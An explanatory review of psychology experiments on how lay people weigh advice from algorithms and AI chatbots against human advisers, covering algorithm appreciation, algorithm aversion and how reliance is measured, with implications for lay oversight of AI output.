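# When lay people trust AI over human experts, and what that means for oversight

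## How reliance on advice is measured

People without expertise in a subject can increasingly get advice on it from both an AI system and a human professional, and the two sometimes disagree. Suppose a patient who has just started a blood-pressure pill develops a dry cough. A chatbot's answer names the pill as the likely cause and suggests asking for a different one. The doctor thinks the cough is left over from a cold and wants the patient to stay on the pill. The patient cannot check the pharmacology but has to decide whether to take the pill tomorrow morning. Researchers have begun to stage such conflicts. *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher, 2025) examined how patients respond when an AI system and a radiologist read the same scan differently. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026)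 describes an experiment at Penn State in which 135 adults talked to a simulated doctor who consulted an AI system for a second opinion. When the AI disagreed, participants perceived more medical uncertainty and saw the doctor as lazier.

Psychologists have disagreed for decades about how people treat advice from a machine. Some hold that lay people give more weight to an algorithm's advice than to the same advice from a person (algorithm appreciation). Others hold that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even if it still outperforms the human they turn to (algorithm aversion). Still others hold that the preference depends on the task. Part of this disagreement comes from measurement, because asking people to pick an advisor often gives a different result from tracking whether the advice changed their minds.

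The patient is a lay overseer, a person without expertise in the subject who decides whether to accept an AI system's output. Lay overseers appear in at least three settings, the most familiar being ordinary chatbot use. These chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and answer in fluent prose. In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people who look up health information online. Of the 63 who had used LLM chatbots for this purpose, 30 had followed the advice and 12 had cross-checked it. Both rates were lower than for search engines and health websites.

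Staff who approve an AI system's output do a similar job for an employer. A clerk may sign off a drafted reply to a benefits claimant without knowing the benefits rules, and a bad approval then harms someone who never saw the draft. Employers can weaken this check without meaning to. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that when an organisation treats its AI system as authoritative, it signals that oversight is unnecessary. AI companies also pay people to judge a model's answers, and train the model to produce more of what those raters preferred. Research reviewed in the same paper finds that raters often prefer confident-sounding answers whether or not they are correct. A rater's mistake can therefore be trained into the model and affect everyone who uses it.

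### The judge-advisor design

Much of the evidence on how people use advice comes from an experimental set-up that psychologists first used for advice between humans. In the judge-advisor design, a participant (the judge) makes a first estimate alone, sees an advisor's estimate, and then gives a revised estimate, often with a bonus for accuracy. The researcher computes how far the participant moved:

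weight on advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) used this design and asked participants to guess a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off the true weight. A participant who first guesses 150 and then settles on 156 has moved 6 of the 13 pounds toward the advice, so the weight on advice is 6/13, or about 0.46. Staying at 150 would give 0 and adopting 163 would give 1. A final guess of 170 or 145 would give a value outside that range, which Logg and colleagues trimmed to 1 or 0 respectively. Such values are rare, perhaps fewer than 5% of cases.

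The weight a judge should give to advice depends on how accurate the advisor is relative to the judge. Suppose their errors are independent and neither tends to estimate too high or too low. If J is the variance of the judge's errors and A is the variance of the advisor's, a final estimate that puts weight w on the advice has error variance (1 − w)²J + w²A, which is smallest when w = J / (J + A). If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5, so the judge should average the two estimates, which halves the error variance. If the advisor's typical error is half the size of the judge's, A is a quarter of J and the best weight rises to 0.8.

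People usually move less than this. Logg and colleagues give 30–35% as the typical shift in earlier research. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) cites a 2006 review's figure of 0.2 to 0.3 and a more recent pooled average of 0.39. The pooled average comes from *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which covers 129 datasets and 17,296 people. Participants in those studies moved 32% of the way towards advisors whose descriptions suggested low quality, 37% towards neutral ones and 48% towards high-quality ones, so they responded to quality, but not by much. A weight of 0.5 is the benchmark for advice from one person who is as good a judge as the participant. The 163 pounds in the photograph experiment was the average guess of 415 people and deserved more weight than that, so even the participant whose final guess was 156 gave it too little.

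An average weight can also hide how individuals responded. A group average of 0.4 could mean that everyone moved two-fifths of the way toward the advice, or that 40% of people adopted it fully and the rest ignored it. This difference matters when lay people are relied on to catch errors. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) models each decision as one of the three responses in its title.

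The patient with the cough fits this design badly because advice to change a pill is not a number, so one cannot take 46% of it. For yes-or-no decisions, researchers count how often people's final answers match the advice (the agreement fraction) or how often people change their first answer after seeing it (the switch fraction). Agreement is the weaker measure because it includes everyone who would have given that answer anyway. Conversations with a chatbot are also hard to measure this way. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the judge-advisor design needs a clear separation between the person's own view and the advice, whereas a chatbot user goes back and forth, accepts one part of an answer and doubts another, and may have formed the first opinion with the chatbot's help.

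### Choices, ratings and what people do

Experimenters can also make people bet on a source. Logg and colleagues had 403 people estimate where a US state ranked by number of departing airline passengers, with a bonus of up to a dollar for accuracy. Before seeing any data on the state, each participant chose whose estimate would set the bonus. Some chose between a statistical model and themselves, others between the model and another participant. This choice is all or nothing, which alone can make the results differ from those for weight on advice. Someone who thinks the model is very slightly better than they are should bet on it every time, but should move only about halfway towards its estimate when revising their own.

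Ratings of trust and of willingness to act on advice are easier to collect than measures of behaviour. Medical studies use them because researchers don't want to give real patients wrong treatment to see who takes it. But these ratings record attitudes, while Ibrahim and colleagues define over-reliance as an action rather than a feeling. They observe that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, whatever they think of it. Conversely, Logg and colleagues cite earlier work in which people stuck with their own intuition even though they recognised that another judgement was more likely to be correct.

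In several experiments, people's preferences among advisors did not match how much the advice influenced them. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, asked people to forecast geopolitical events. Participants preferred human advisors on politics and algorithms on economics, but these preferences had no effect on how persuasive they found the advice. They responded mainly to how far the advice was from their own forecast and how confident the advisor was relative to them. In *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025), forecasters tended to pick advisors that combined human and algorithmic input, but the source they picked made no difference to how they revised their beliefs.

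The same split appears with chatbots. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with an LLM, another person, or nobody before deciding with real incentives. They rated the LLMs as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, and also as more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter the person they advise. Donations did not detectably differ across the three conditions, so ratings alone would have made AI advice look more influential than the donations indicate.

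The choice of measure can reverse a finding. After getting feedback on outcomes, people turned away from algorithmic forecasts in some studies and towards them in others. Harvey and De Baets (2024), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, noticed that the studies finding a turn away had asked for preferences, while the others had measured advice-taking. When they asked for preferences on the kind of task that had previously shown a turn towards algorithms, the conflict disappeared. For oversight, measures of behaviour have to come first, because a patient may rate a doctor as more trustworthy than an AI and still follow the AI's advice to stop taking a pill.

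### Labels and content

When people follow a chatbot over a doctor, they might be responding to the advice itself or to its named source. A label effect is a difference in trust caused only by how the source is named, when the content is the same. In the photograph experiment, for example, Logg and colleagues told some participants that 163 pounds was the average estimate of earlier participants, and told others that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. Both descriptions were true, since averaging is a simple algorithm. Participants gave the number more weight when they were told it came from an algorithm, and the number itself could not explain the difference because it was the same in both groups.

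A content effect is a difference in reliance that comes from the text of the advice when its source is hidden. To test for one, a researcher might show people unlabeled replies from a doctor and a chatbot to the same question and ask which they would follow. Length, tone, confidence and the number of reasons can all affect the choice, as can accuracy, if readers can detect it.

An experiment that presents advice as a bare number cannot show whether fluent prose persuades people, and a blind comparison does not test how they respond once they learn that a machine wrote the text. Real users usually encounter the prose and the label together. In the chat logs that Maier and colleagues analysed, the LLMs shared more facts than the human advisors and justified their recommendations more often, so some of their advantage in the ratings may have come from the content of their advice rather than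 from their being LLMs. To separate the two effects, researchers have to test each text under each label.

### When the advice is right and when it is wrong

Weight on advice, trust ratings and choices don't measure whether people were right to follow the advice. To measure that, a researcher needs to know the correct answer. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. An overseer's job is to accept correct advice and reject wrong advice.

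Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, counted all four. They asked 240 people, none of them professional car dealers or appraisers, whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. An AI system advised on every car and was right 75% of the time. One group saw only its overall verdict. Another also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications, with an explanation for each verdict. (Two further groups saw displays in between.)

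| Case | Verdict only (% of decisions) | Fullest display (% of decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, person accepts | 50.8 | 58.0 |
| AI right, person rejects (under-reliance) | 24.2 | 17.0 |
| AI wrong, person accepts (over-reliance) | 14.1 | 16.1 |
| AI wrong, person rejects | 10.9 | 8.9 |

Participants with the fullest display made more correct decisions than those who saw only the AI's verdict, 66.9% against 61.8%. This was mostly because they agreed with the AI more often, and it was right three times out of four. Their ability to detect errors changed little. Error detection means rejecting wrong answers more often than right ones, so measuring it requires both rejection rates; a person who rejects everything catches every error without distinguishing right advice from wrong. People who saw only the verdict rejected 43.8% of wrong advice and 32.2% of right advice, a gap of 11.6 percentage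 points. With the fullest display, the figures were 35.4% and 22.6%, a gap of 12.8 points.

Some researchers also consider what the person thought before seeing the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which used lay people or crowd workers, and found that the field has not settled on one definition. The older scheme counts people as over-relying if they start with a wrong answer, see the same wrong answer from the AI and keep it, even though the advice did not change their answer. A newer scheme, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) follows, counts only decisions where the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is correct. Over-reliance then means giving up a right answer for a wrong one. This is a cleaner test of influence, but it requires an answer given before the advice, so it cannot be applied to the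 used-car study, where participants saw the advice alongside the listing.

Over-reliance in a single case does not show that deferring was a bad policy. A participant in the used-car experiment who accepted every verdict would have caught no errors but scored 75%, better than the average in any of the four groups. Across the experiment, people rejected more than two correct verdicts for every wrong one they caught. Whether a human check is worth having depends on how many correct verdicts can be lost per error caught before the check does more harm than good. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes two causes of poor results: following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and failing to tell which cases to follow it on.

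Deferring to an AI system is a mistake only when the system is less reliable than the alternative. That alternative may be the person's own guess or, for the patient, a doctor who may have listened to the chest and read the history. Logg and colleagues warn that comparisons with a single expert such as a doctor are hard to interpret because it is unclear how much weight one expert's opinion should get. The better choice for the patient is whichever of the two, chatbot or doctor, is right more often about coughs like this one, even if its advice turns out to be wrong this time.

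## The view that lay people favour algorithmic advice

The patient with the cough probably doesn't know whether chatbots or doctors are right more often about coughs. In such cases people rely on a general belief about which kind of source is better, and psychologists long assumed that this belief favoured humans over machines. The assumption dates back at least to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl described clinical experts who doubted that statistical formulas could predict better than they could. Those experts had a stake in defending their own judgement, though, and studies of lay people sometimes found the opposite. Logg and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which people working on logic problems agreed with an argument more when they thought it came from an "expert system" than when they thought it came from a human. Logg and colleagues' own experiments provide the strongest evidence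 that lay people favour algorithms.

### The same advice under two labels

Most of these experiments measure label effects. Experiment 1A was the photograph task, with its advice of 163 pounds. In Experiment 1B, participants saw a song's past positions on the Billboard Hot 100 chart, forecast its next position and then received advice. In Experiment 1C, participants read about a man or a woman, saw a photograph of a possible date, and predicted how attractive and funny the person would find the date and how much the two would enjoy dinner together. Experiment 2 used the photograph again, but the human advisor was now a single participant.

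| Experiment and task | Participants | Human source named | Weight on advice, human label | Weight on advice, algorithm label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: body weight | 202 | Average of earlier participants | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 1B: song rankings | 215 | 275 earlier participants | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| 1C: attraction | 286 | 48 people | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 2: body weight, one advisor shown | 102 | One other participant | 0.35 | 0.50 |

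The gap is 0.12 to 0.16 each time, even on romantic attraction, where one might expect people to trust other people. In the photograph task, the algorithm label raised the average weight by half. However, the standard deviation within each group was more than twice the gap between the groups, so many people who saw the algorithm label changed their estimates less than many who saw the human one. The label also affected confidence. Participants rated the chance that their estimate was within ten pounds of the truth, and after the advice this rating rose from 71 to 80 out of 100 with the algorithm label and from 71 to 75 with the human one. Older participants relied on the algorithm as much as younger ones.

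Researchers in the field did not predict this result. In Experiment 1D, Logg and colleagues showed 119 of them the matchmaking materials and offered a better chance at a $100 bonus for more accurate predictions. On average, the researchers predicted that participants would give the human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but participants gave the algorithm's advice more weight. Senior researchers were no more accurate than graduate students.

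Participants who saw only one source of advice might have had a preference that would show only in a direct comparison. In Experiment 2, a third group of 52 people therefore chose whether an algorithm or another participant would advise them on the photograph task. Thirty-nine of them (75%) chose the algorithm.

### Betting on the algorithm or on oneself

In Experiment 3, participants' bonuses depended on an estimate of how a US state ranked by departing airline passengers. Given the choice, 88% of people chose the statistical model's estimate over another participant's, and 66% chose it over their own.

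Participants' confidence in the model hardly differed between the two groups (average ratings of 3.80 and 3.72), so the drop of 22 percentage points can't come from a lower opinion of the algorithm. But they were more confident in their own estimate than in another participant's (2.86 and 2.53). This extra confidence was overconfidence, because they gave the ratings before seeing any data on the state, and people cannot on average be better than a randomly chosen member of their own group. Some participants may also have liked having the bonus depend on their own work, and the experiment cannot separate this preference from overconfidence.

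In a study that offered only a choice between the model and oneself, 34% of people would have rejected the model, and the researchers might have concluded that a third of people distrust algorithms. But only 12% rejected the model in favour of another person, so roughly two-thirds of the apparent distrust came from people's regard for themselves.

The 88% figure also has a weakness, because some participants may have been trusting the analysts who developed the model rather than the model itself. Participants read that the model was "sophisticated" and that its developers were experienced transportation analysts, but they read nothing recommending the other participant.

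### How much weight the advice deserved

People can prefer an algorithm to a person and still give it too little weight. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues told one group that their advice came from one person picked at random from 314, and told the other that it came from an algorithm that used the estimates of all 314. On average, participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34.

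One other person's estimate deserves a weight of 0.5. An average of 314 estimates deserves far more. If the errors are independent and each of the 314 people is about as accurate as the judge, the average has 1/314 of the judge's error variance, and the best weight on it is 314/315, or practically 1. Participants therefore fell short by 0.26 for the person and by 0.66 for the algorithm. The paper gives these two shortfalls in the same form as its weights, and it's easy to misread them as saying that people gave the algorithm a weight of 0.66. They mean nearly the opposite: participants preferred the algorithm's advice and undervalued it more. (The description didn't say that the algorithm took an average, so a participant who was unsure what it had done with the 314 estimates had some reason to hold back.)

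In recent experiments with AI advice, people also held on to their first judgement. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people judged from photographs whether someone was over 21. Their first judgements were right 61% of the time and the AI's recommendations 76%, yet they left their stated belief unchanged in 78.6% of cases. Often the AI had agreed with them, but a standard model of belief updating, fitted to the data, also indicated that they gave its recommendations too little weight. Telling half of them how accurate the AI was didn't change the pattern. In a pension investment task, *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) found that most participants moved in the direction the AI recommended but still gave considerable weight to their initial judgement. Neither experiment included a human advisor, so they can't show whether people favour AI advice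 over human advice, but they do show that people who favour it wouldn't necessarily defer to it.

### Replications

*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) reports the closest independent test. In three experiments with preregistered hypotheses, about 1,500 people estimated how many people were in a photograph. The advice came either from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or from the average guess of 5,000 other people. The comparison is demanding because the average guess of a crowd that size is often very accurate.

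In the first experiment, the algorithm label added 0.11 to the weight on advice for easy photographs and a further 0.04 for hard ones. In the second, each participant received advice from both sources, and the average label effect was smaller, at 0.07. Most of that effect came from hard photographs, and the effect for easy ones was too small to distinguish from zero. In the third experiment, which included bad advice, the effect was 0.06. The result therefore replicates, but the effect is about half as large as Logg and colleagues found, or a little more, and depends partly on difficulty. Logg and colleagues found no link between difficulty and reliance in the photograph task, but they only asked people how hard they found one photograph, whereas Bogert and colleagues varied the difficulty.

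Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2021), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, told participants that their advisor was 80% accurate, whether it was labelled human or AI. This should remove any advantage the AI label has because people assume AI is more accurate. Participants placed a slider between two answers, saw the advice and could move the slider again. The researchers counted how often participants moved it by more than a small threshold after seeing the advice.

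| Task | Responses changed, human label (%) | Responses changed, AI label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dating a painting | 46.0 | 52.3 |
| Recognising a city | 48.2 | 54.5 |
| Guessing income from census data | 41.8 | 47.5 |
| Spotting sarcasm | 39.8 | 34.0 |

The AI label made people about six percentage points more likely to respond to the advice on three tasks, and about six points less likely on the sarcasm task. Among people who did respond, the label did not detectably change how far they moved their answers. Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude that people first decide whether to use the advice and then how much, and that the source affects only the first decision. The extra use helped on the painting task, where accuracy rose by 11.8 points with the AI label and 7.1 with the human label.

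Kovach and colleagues re-analysed the same data by plotting people's beliefs after the advice against their beliefs before it, and the patterns for human and AI advice looked alike. The two analyses are compatible, because a label that changes whether people react in six cases out of a hundred, and has the opposite effect on one task in four, will barely show in a plot of average beliefs. But the re-analysis does show that the effect is small when human and AI advice have the same stated accuracy.

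### Why people credit algorithms before any experience

One could reasonably have predicted that lay people would be reluctant to take advice from a machine. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) points out that people take advice more readily from others who resemble them, and that a chatbot resembles them less than any stranger does. The paper describes the existing evidence as mixed, with some studies finding aversion to algorithmic advice, some appreciation and some neither.

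Logg and colleagues suggest that people have a "theory of machine", or everyday beliefs about what information an algorithm uses, what it does with that information and how good the result is. When they asked 226 people what an algorithm is, 42% described mathematics or a calculation and 26% a step-by-step procedure, so most had a roughly correct idea. In the photograph task, people who were better with numbers also gave the algorithm more weight (a correlation of 0.21), but skill with numbers was not linked to the weight they gave human advice. This fits the idea that people who understand calculation expect more from it, although the correlation accounts for only about 4% of the variation.

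If people rely on such beliefs, they should follow an algorithm on tasks where they think algorithms do well. Vodrahalli and colleagues asked participants whether an AI or the average person would be better at their task. On average, participants favoured the AI for paintings, cities and incomes, and the human for sarcasm, which matches the direction of the label effect on all four tasks. Individuals were also more likely to respond to advice from the source they thought better. However, when the researchers repeated the painting task with the advisor's stated accuracy changed to 65% or 95%, the link between belief and response disappeared at 65% and turned negative at 95%. A stated accuracy figure may change how much people rely on their general beliefs, but the data don't show how.

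How the human advisor is described also matters. In the song experiment, participants read either that the forecast combined the estimates of 275 other participants or simply that an algorithm had produced it. Only the second description let them imagine an algorithm with access to sales and streaming data, and people tend to undervalue the average of a crowd anyway. The apparent preference for algorithms could therefore partly reflect a low opinion of the crowd's estimates. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites research in which changing how competent the human and the algorithm sounded was enough to produce appreciation in one case and aversion in another. People may also judge the organisation behind a system. A review, *Advice from artificial intelligence*, describes a retirement investment study in which participants' use of AI advice depended on how expert and trustworthy they thought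 the firm providing it was.

Newer evidence suggests that people trust chatbots, too, before seeing whether their advice is good. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer questions about science, logic and probability, discuss some of them with an advisor for up to five minutes each, and then answer again. Reliance on LLMs tended to be high in the first conversations and fell only when participants got evidence that the advice was wrong.

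### What the original experiments left out

The human advice in Logg and colleagues' first three experiments came from peers, either one other participant or the average of many. Logg and colleagues used peers to keep the quality of the advice equal, and they acknowledge that people may prefer human experts to algorithms, perhaps more strongly than they prefer algorithms to peers. These experiments did not test the choice between a chatbot and a doctor that the patient with the cough faces.

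The preference for algorithmic advice is less clear in experiments that describe the human as a professional. In Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026), *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, 60 people played an assistant physician who had to decide between two illnesses. They saw a symptom and up to three earlier diagnoses, each from a human or an AI clinician, and learned that each of these clues was right two times out of three. Each clue should therefore have doubled the odds of the illness it pointed to, whoever supplied it, but participants gave extra weight to the human diagnoses. In a second study, where the accuracy of the sources varied, participants favoured neither humans nor AI.

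Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, tested 69 people in a forecasting game in a university course. The advice was labelled as coming from an organisation's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. The average weight participants gave the advice was 0.38 for the organisation's AI, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the human expert. But when the researchers pooled all the rounds and fitted a single weight for each source, the organisation's AI came first with 0.65 and the other two tied at 0.55. The second method counts rounds more heavily if the advice was far from the first forecast. Participants also all met the sources in the same order and on different tasks, so neither ranking is good evidence of a label effect.

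In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, where the human advisors were fellow participants, people trusted the LLMs 83% of the time and the humans 65%. This 18-point gap is larger than the label effects on numerical advice, but it isn't a label effect alone, because the LLMs and the humans wrote their own arguments and the LLMs may have argued better. The same paper found that conversations with an LLM were much more persuasive than a bare statement of its answer, so the content of the conversation probably accounts for some of the gap. The higher ratings for LLMs that Maier and colleagues found are ambiguous in the same way.

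The original experiments also used good advice. Since 163 pounds was almost exactly right, anyone who followed the algorithm more closely did better, and the photograph task could not show whether people would also follow bad advice. In their third experiment, Bogert and colleagues made half of the advice twice the true number. Participants gave this advice less weight than correct advice, and the reduction was larger for the algorithm (more than 0.14) than for the crowd (0.11). The weight people give an algorithm's advice therefore seems to depend partly on whether the advice looks plausible. Someone looking at the photograph may notice that a number is far too high, but a patient has no comparable way to notice that a chatbot has blamed the wrong drug.

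Finally, nobody in Logg and colleagues' first three experiments had seen the algorithm fail. Logg and colleagues say they set this limit deliberately, because people often have to act on a forecast years before anyone can check it. Their results therefore do not contradict the best-known evidence for algorithm aversion, from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, whose participants turned away from an algorithm after seeing its errors. Before seeing any results, people in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments had either preferred the algorithm or been indifferent. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, by contrast, participants learned after each conversation whether their answer was correct, and some of the advisors were right only half the time. LLMs still had the advantage over humans, and a record of correct advice raised trust in LLMs more than in human advisors.

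If this view is right, lay reviewers won't distrust an answer just because a machine produced it, and may accept it more readily than the same answer from a colleague. An organisation that relies on them to catch errors would have to give them a reason to doubt the system, for example by showing them cases it got wrong.

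## The view that people drop algorithms after seeing them err

Showing people a system's errors can also make them give up on it when it is still the better choice. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this tendency in *Algorithm Aversion*. In their example, people who lose 20 minutes on the drive to work because of a detour they chose tend to shrug it off, but many would hesitate to use a navigation app again if it had picked the detour.

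### Betting on a model after watching it

In Study 1, 361 participants played admissions officers at a business school. They read real applicants' test scores, work experience and other details, and predicted how successful each had been, as a percentile of the class. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information.

Participants were divided into four groups. One group watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the student's true percentile after each. Another made 15 forecasts of their own, with the same feedback. A third made their own forecasts and also saw the model's, and the control group skipped this stage. All participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students. They earned a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. The model's forecasts were worth $1.78 on average, compared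 with $1.38 for participants' own.

*An example data analysis* re-analyses the original data from Study 1 and gives the number of people each choice rate is based on. *Reproducing the original findings* does the same for Study 3b, a larger study with a different task.

| Forecasts seen before choosing | Chose the model, Study 1 (%) | Chose the model, Study 3b (%) | Confidence in the model, Study 1 (1–5) | Confidence in oneself, Study 1 (1–5) |
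|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 54 | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Own | 63 | 60 | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| Model's | 26 | 44 | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 23 | 42 | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Nearly two-thirds of the people who had not seen the model make forecasts bet on it, compared with only about a quarter of those who had. Seeing their own errors barely changed people's choices, even though those errors were larger than the model's.

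Studies 3a and 3b used the task that Logg and colleagues later borrowed, ranking US states by departing airline passengers. The model's advantage was much bigger on this task. In Study 3b, people who saw both sets of forecasts were off by 8.3 ranks on average and the model by 4.4. Study 3b repeated Study 3a with 1,036 people because some earlier, similar studies had given weaker results. Seeing the model's forecasts still made people less likely to choose it, but the drop was smaller than in Study 1. Study 4 returned to the admissions task and asked 354 people to choose between the model and a participant from Study 1. Here too, people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, so attachment to one's own judgement can't be the whole cause. But people chose the model over a stranger more often than they chose it over themselves.

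Across the five studies, the 741 participants who saw both sets of forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, although 610 of them (82%) had watched it beat the human on average. In Studies 1, 3b and 4, even those who had seen the model win chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform. In Study 3a, this difference was too small to rule out chance.

These findings are consistent with algorithm appreciation because people who had seen no forecasts either preferred the model (65% chose it in Study 1) or split almost evenly (54% in Study 3b), as noted in the previous section. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) had people evaluate answers to economic questions and varied the information they had about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers.

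### Why the model's errors counted for more

Participants' lower opinion of the model was partly justified. In Study 1, the control group guessed that the model would be within five percentiles of the truth 47% of the time. The true figure was about 18%, judging by the average bonus of $1.78 for ten of the model's forecasts, at a dollar per hit. People who had watched the model guessed 28%, which was still too high but much closer.

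Participants also overrated themselves. The control group put their own hit rate at 37%, when it was about 14%. Seeing both sets of forecasts lowered participants' opinion of the model, but they still put its hit rate at 37% and their own at 32%. By these estimates, which they gave after choosing, betting on the model would have earned them more. Yet 77% of them had bet on themselves, so their mistake was in not acting on their beliefs.

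Confidence ratings help explain the size of the drop. Watching the model lowered people's average confidence in it by about half a point on a five-point scale, to the same level as their confidence in themselves. Most people who were equally confident in both chose the human, especially if they had seen the model perform. A modest loss of confidence can therefore cause a large shift in an all-or-nothing choice, and a measure such as how much weight people gave the model's advice might have shown a much smaller effect.

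Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human. Seeing the model's forecasts lowered confidence in it in all four studies that varied what people saw, but seeing the human's forecasts lowered confidence in the human only in Study 4. That was the only one of the four in which the human was a stranger rather than the participant. People have a lifetime of evidence about their own judgement, so 15 more forecasts should change their view of it less than their view of an unfamiliar model. In Study 4, confidence fell from 3.11 to 2.79 for the stranger and from 3.30 to 2.86 for the model after people saw their forecasts. The difference between these falls is small, although the stranger made larger errors and so arguably deserved the bigger fall. For a patient, a new doctor is more like the stranger in Study 4 than like the patient's own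 judgement.

Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti later proposed that people choose human forecasters partly because they hope for a near-perfect forecast. The business school Chicago Booth reports that they found people feel a bigger difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by two than between forecasts that are off by 10 and 12. Suppose displeasure grows with the square root of the error. A model that is always off by 9 then causes a displeasure of 3. A human who is exactly right half the time and off by 20 the other half causes about 2.2 on average, so someone who reacts this way prefers the human, even though the human's average error is 10 and the model's is 9. In one of their experiments, people chose their own predictions more often as the task became less predictable, even though the algorithm always followed the best possible strategy.

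This account doesn't fully explain the 2015 results. In Study 3b, every group thought the model was more likely than they were to rank a state exactly right. Among participants who believed this, 63% bet on the model if they had not seen it perform and 55% if they had.

### Letting people adjust the forecast

In a follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tried to reduce the effect by giving people some control over the forecasts. They asked 288 participants to predict high-school students' percentiles on a maths test, and told them beforehand that a model they could use was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to choose between the model's unaltered forecasts and their own, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts, 73%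 did.

People were more likely to choose a model if they could adjust its forecasts, but how much they could adjust them made little difference. In a second study with 816 people, 47% chose a model they could not adjust, compared with 71% when they could change its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5, and 68% with a limit of 2. Moving a forecast by two percentiles can do little to correct a model that is typically off by 17.5 percentiles, so the additional people who chose the model probably weren't expecting much extra accuracy. People also adjusted the forecasts less than they were allowed to, with those limited to 2 percentiles moving them by 1.33 on average.

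A third study tested whether people would stay with the model after feedback. The 818 participants used it for ten forecasts, learned the average error, and chose a method for ten more. In every group, more than 80% kept using the model in some form, mostly with adjustments. Of those who could adjust it in the first round, 30% chose to use it without changes in the second, compared with 12% of those who could not. This is encouraging for anyone who wants people to use good algorithms, but the feedback was milder than in 2015, when participants watched the model mispredict one student after another.

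Adjustments often made the algorithm's forecasts worse, and limiting them reduced the error. In the second round, average error was 17.9 percentiles for people who could adjust by up to 10, 20.3 for people who could adjust freely, and 24.5 for people who used only their own forecasts.

A further experiment with 2,014 people suggests that people value control over forecasts from other people as well as from algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants a model's forecasts and others those of a previous participant, and described both sources as off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Letting participants adjust the forecasts by 5 percentiles raised the share choosing the model from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing the person from 21% to 41%. Even without this option, participants who learned about the errors from a summary chose the model more than twice as often as the equally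 inaccurate person. Knowing that an algorithm is imperfect is evidently not enough to make people prefer a person.

Letting people adjust an algorithm's output has benefits, but it can also weaken oversight. A clerk who can change a few words in an AI-drafted reply may approve it more readily, even if the changes don't fix what is wrong with it.

### Errors that nobody notices

Participants in the 2015 experiments saw the right answer as a number after each forecast and could compare it with the prediction, but the patient with the cough gets no such clear feedback. If the patient changes pills and the cough stops, the chatbot may have been right, or a cold may have run its course. Dietvorst and colleagues themselves expected people to be more willing to use algorithms when they don't see the errors, or when the algorithm is out of sight, as it often is in a doctor's office.

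Dijkstra (1999), in *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, studied how 71 people responded to wrong advice from an expert system, an early type of AI program. Thirty-six of them agreed with the wrong advice every time. They put in less mental effort, found the cases easier and did worse on recall questions than the people who disagreed at least once. Dijkstra concludes that they had hardly studied the advice and simply trusted the system. If so, they probably never noticed the errors, and their agreement doesn't contradict algorithm aversion, which is a reaction to errors people have seen. In *Persuasiveness of expert systems* (1998), 84 participants judged expert systems to be more objective and rational than human advisors who gave the same arguments, so people may also see less need to check a machine.

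Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured how much people's trust in an AI depends on whether they notice its errors. Each of 800 participants read an AI model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable. Some participants read reasoning from which the researchers had removed a necessary step, or to which they had added a contradiction or an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they would trust the system with similar judgements.

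| Reasoning shown | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|
| No error | 3.23 |
| Error present, participant missed it | 3.12 |
| Error present, participant noticed it | 1.99 |

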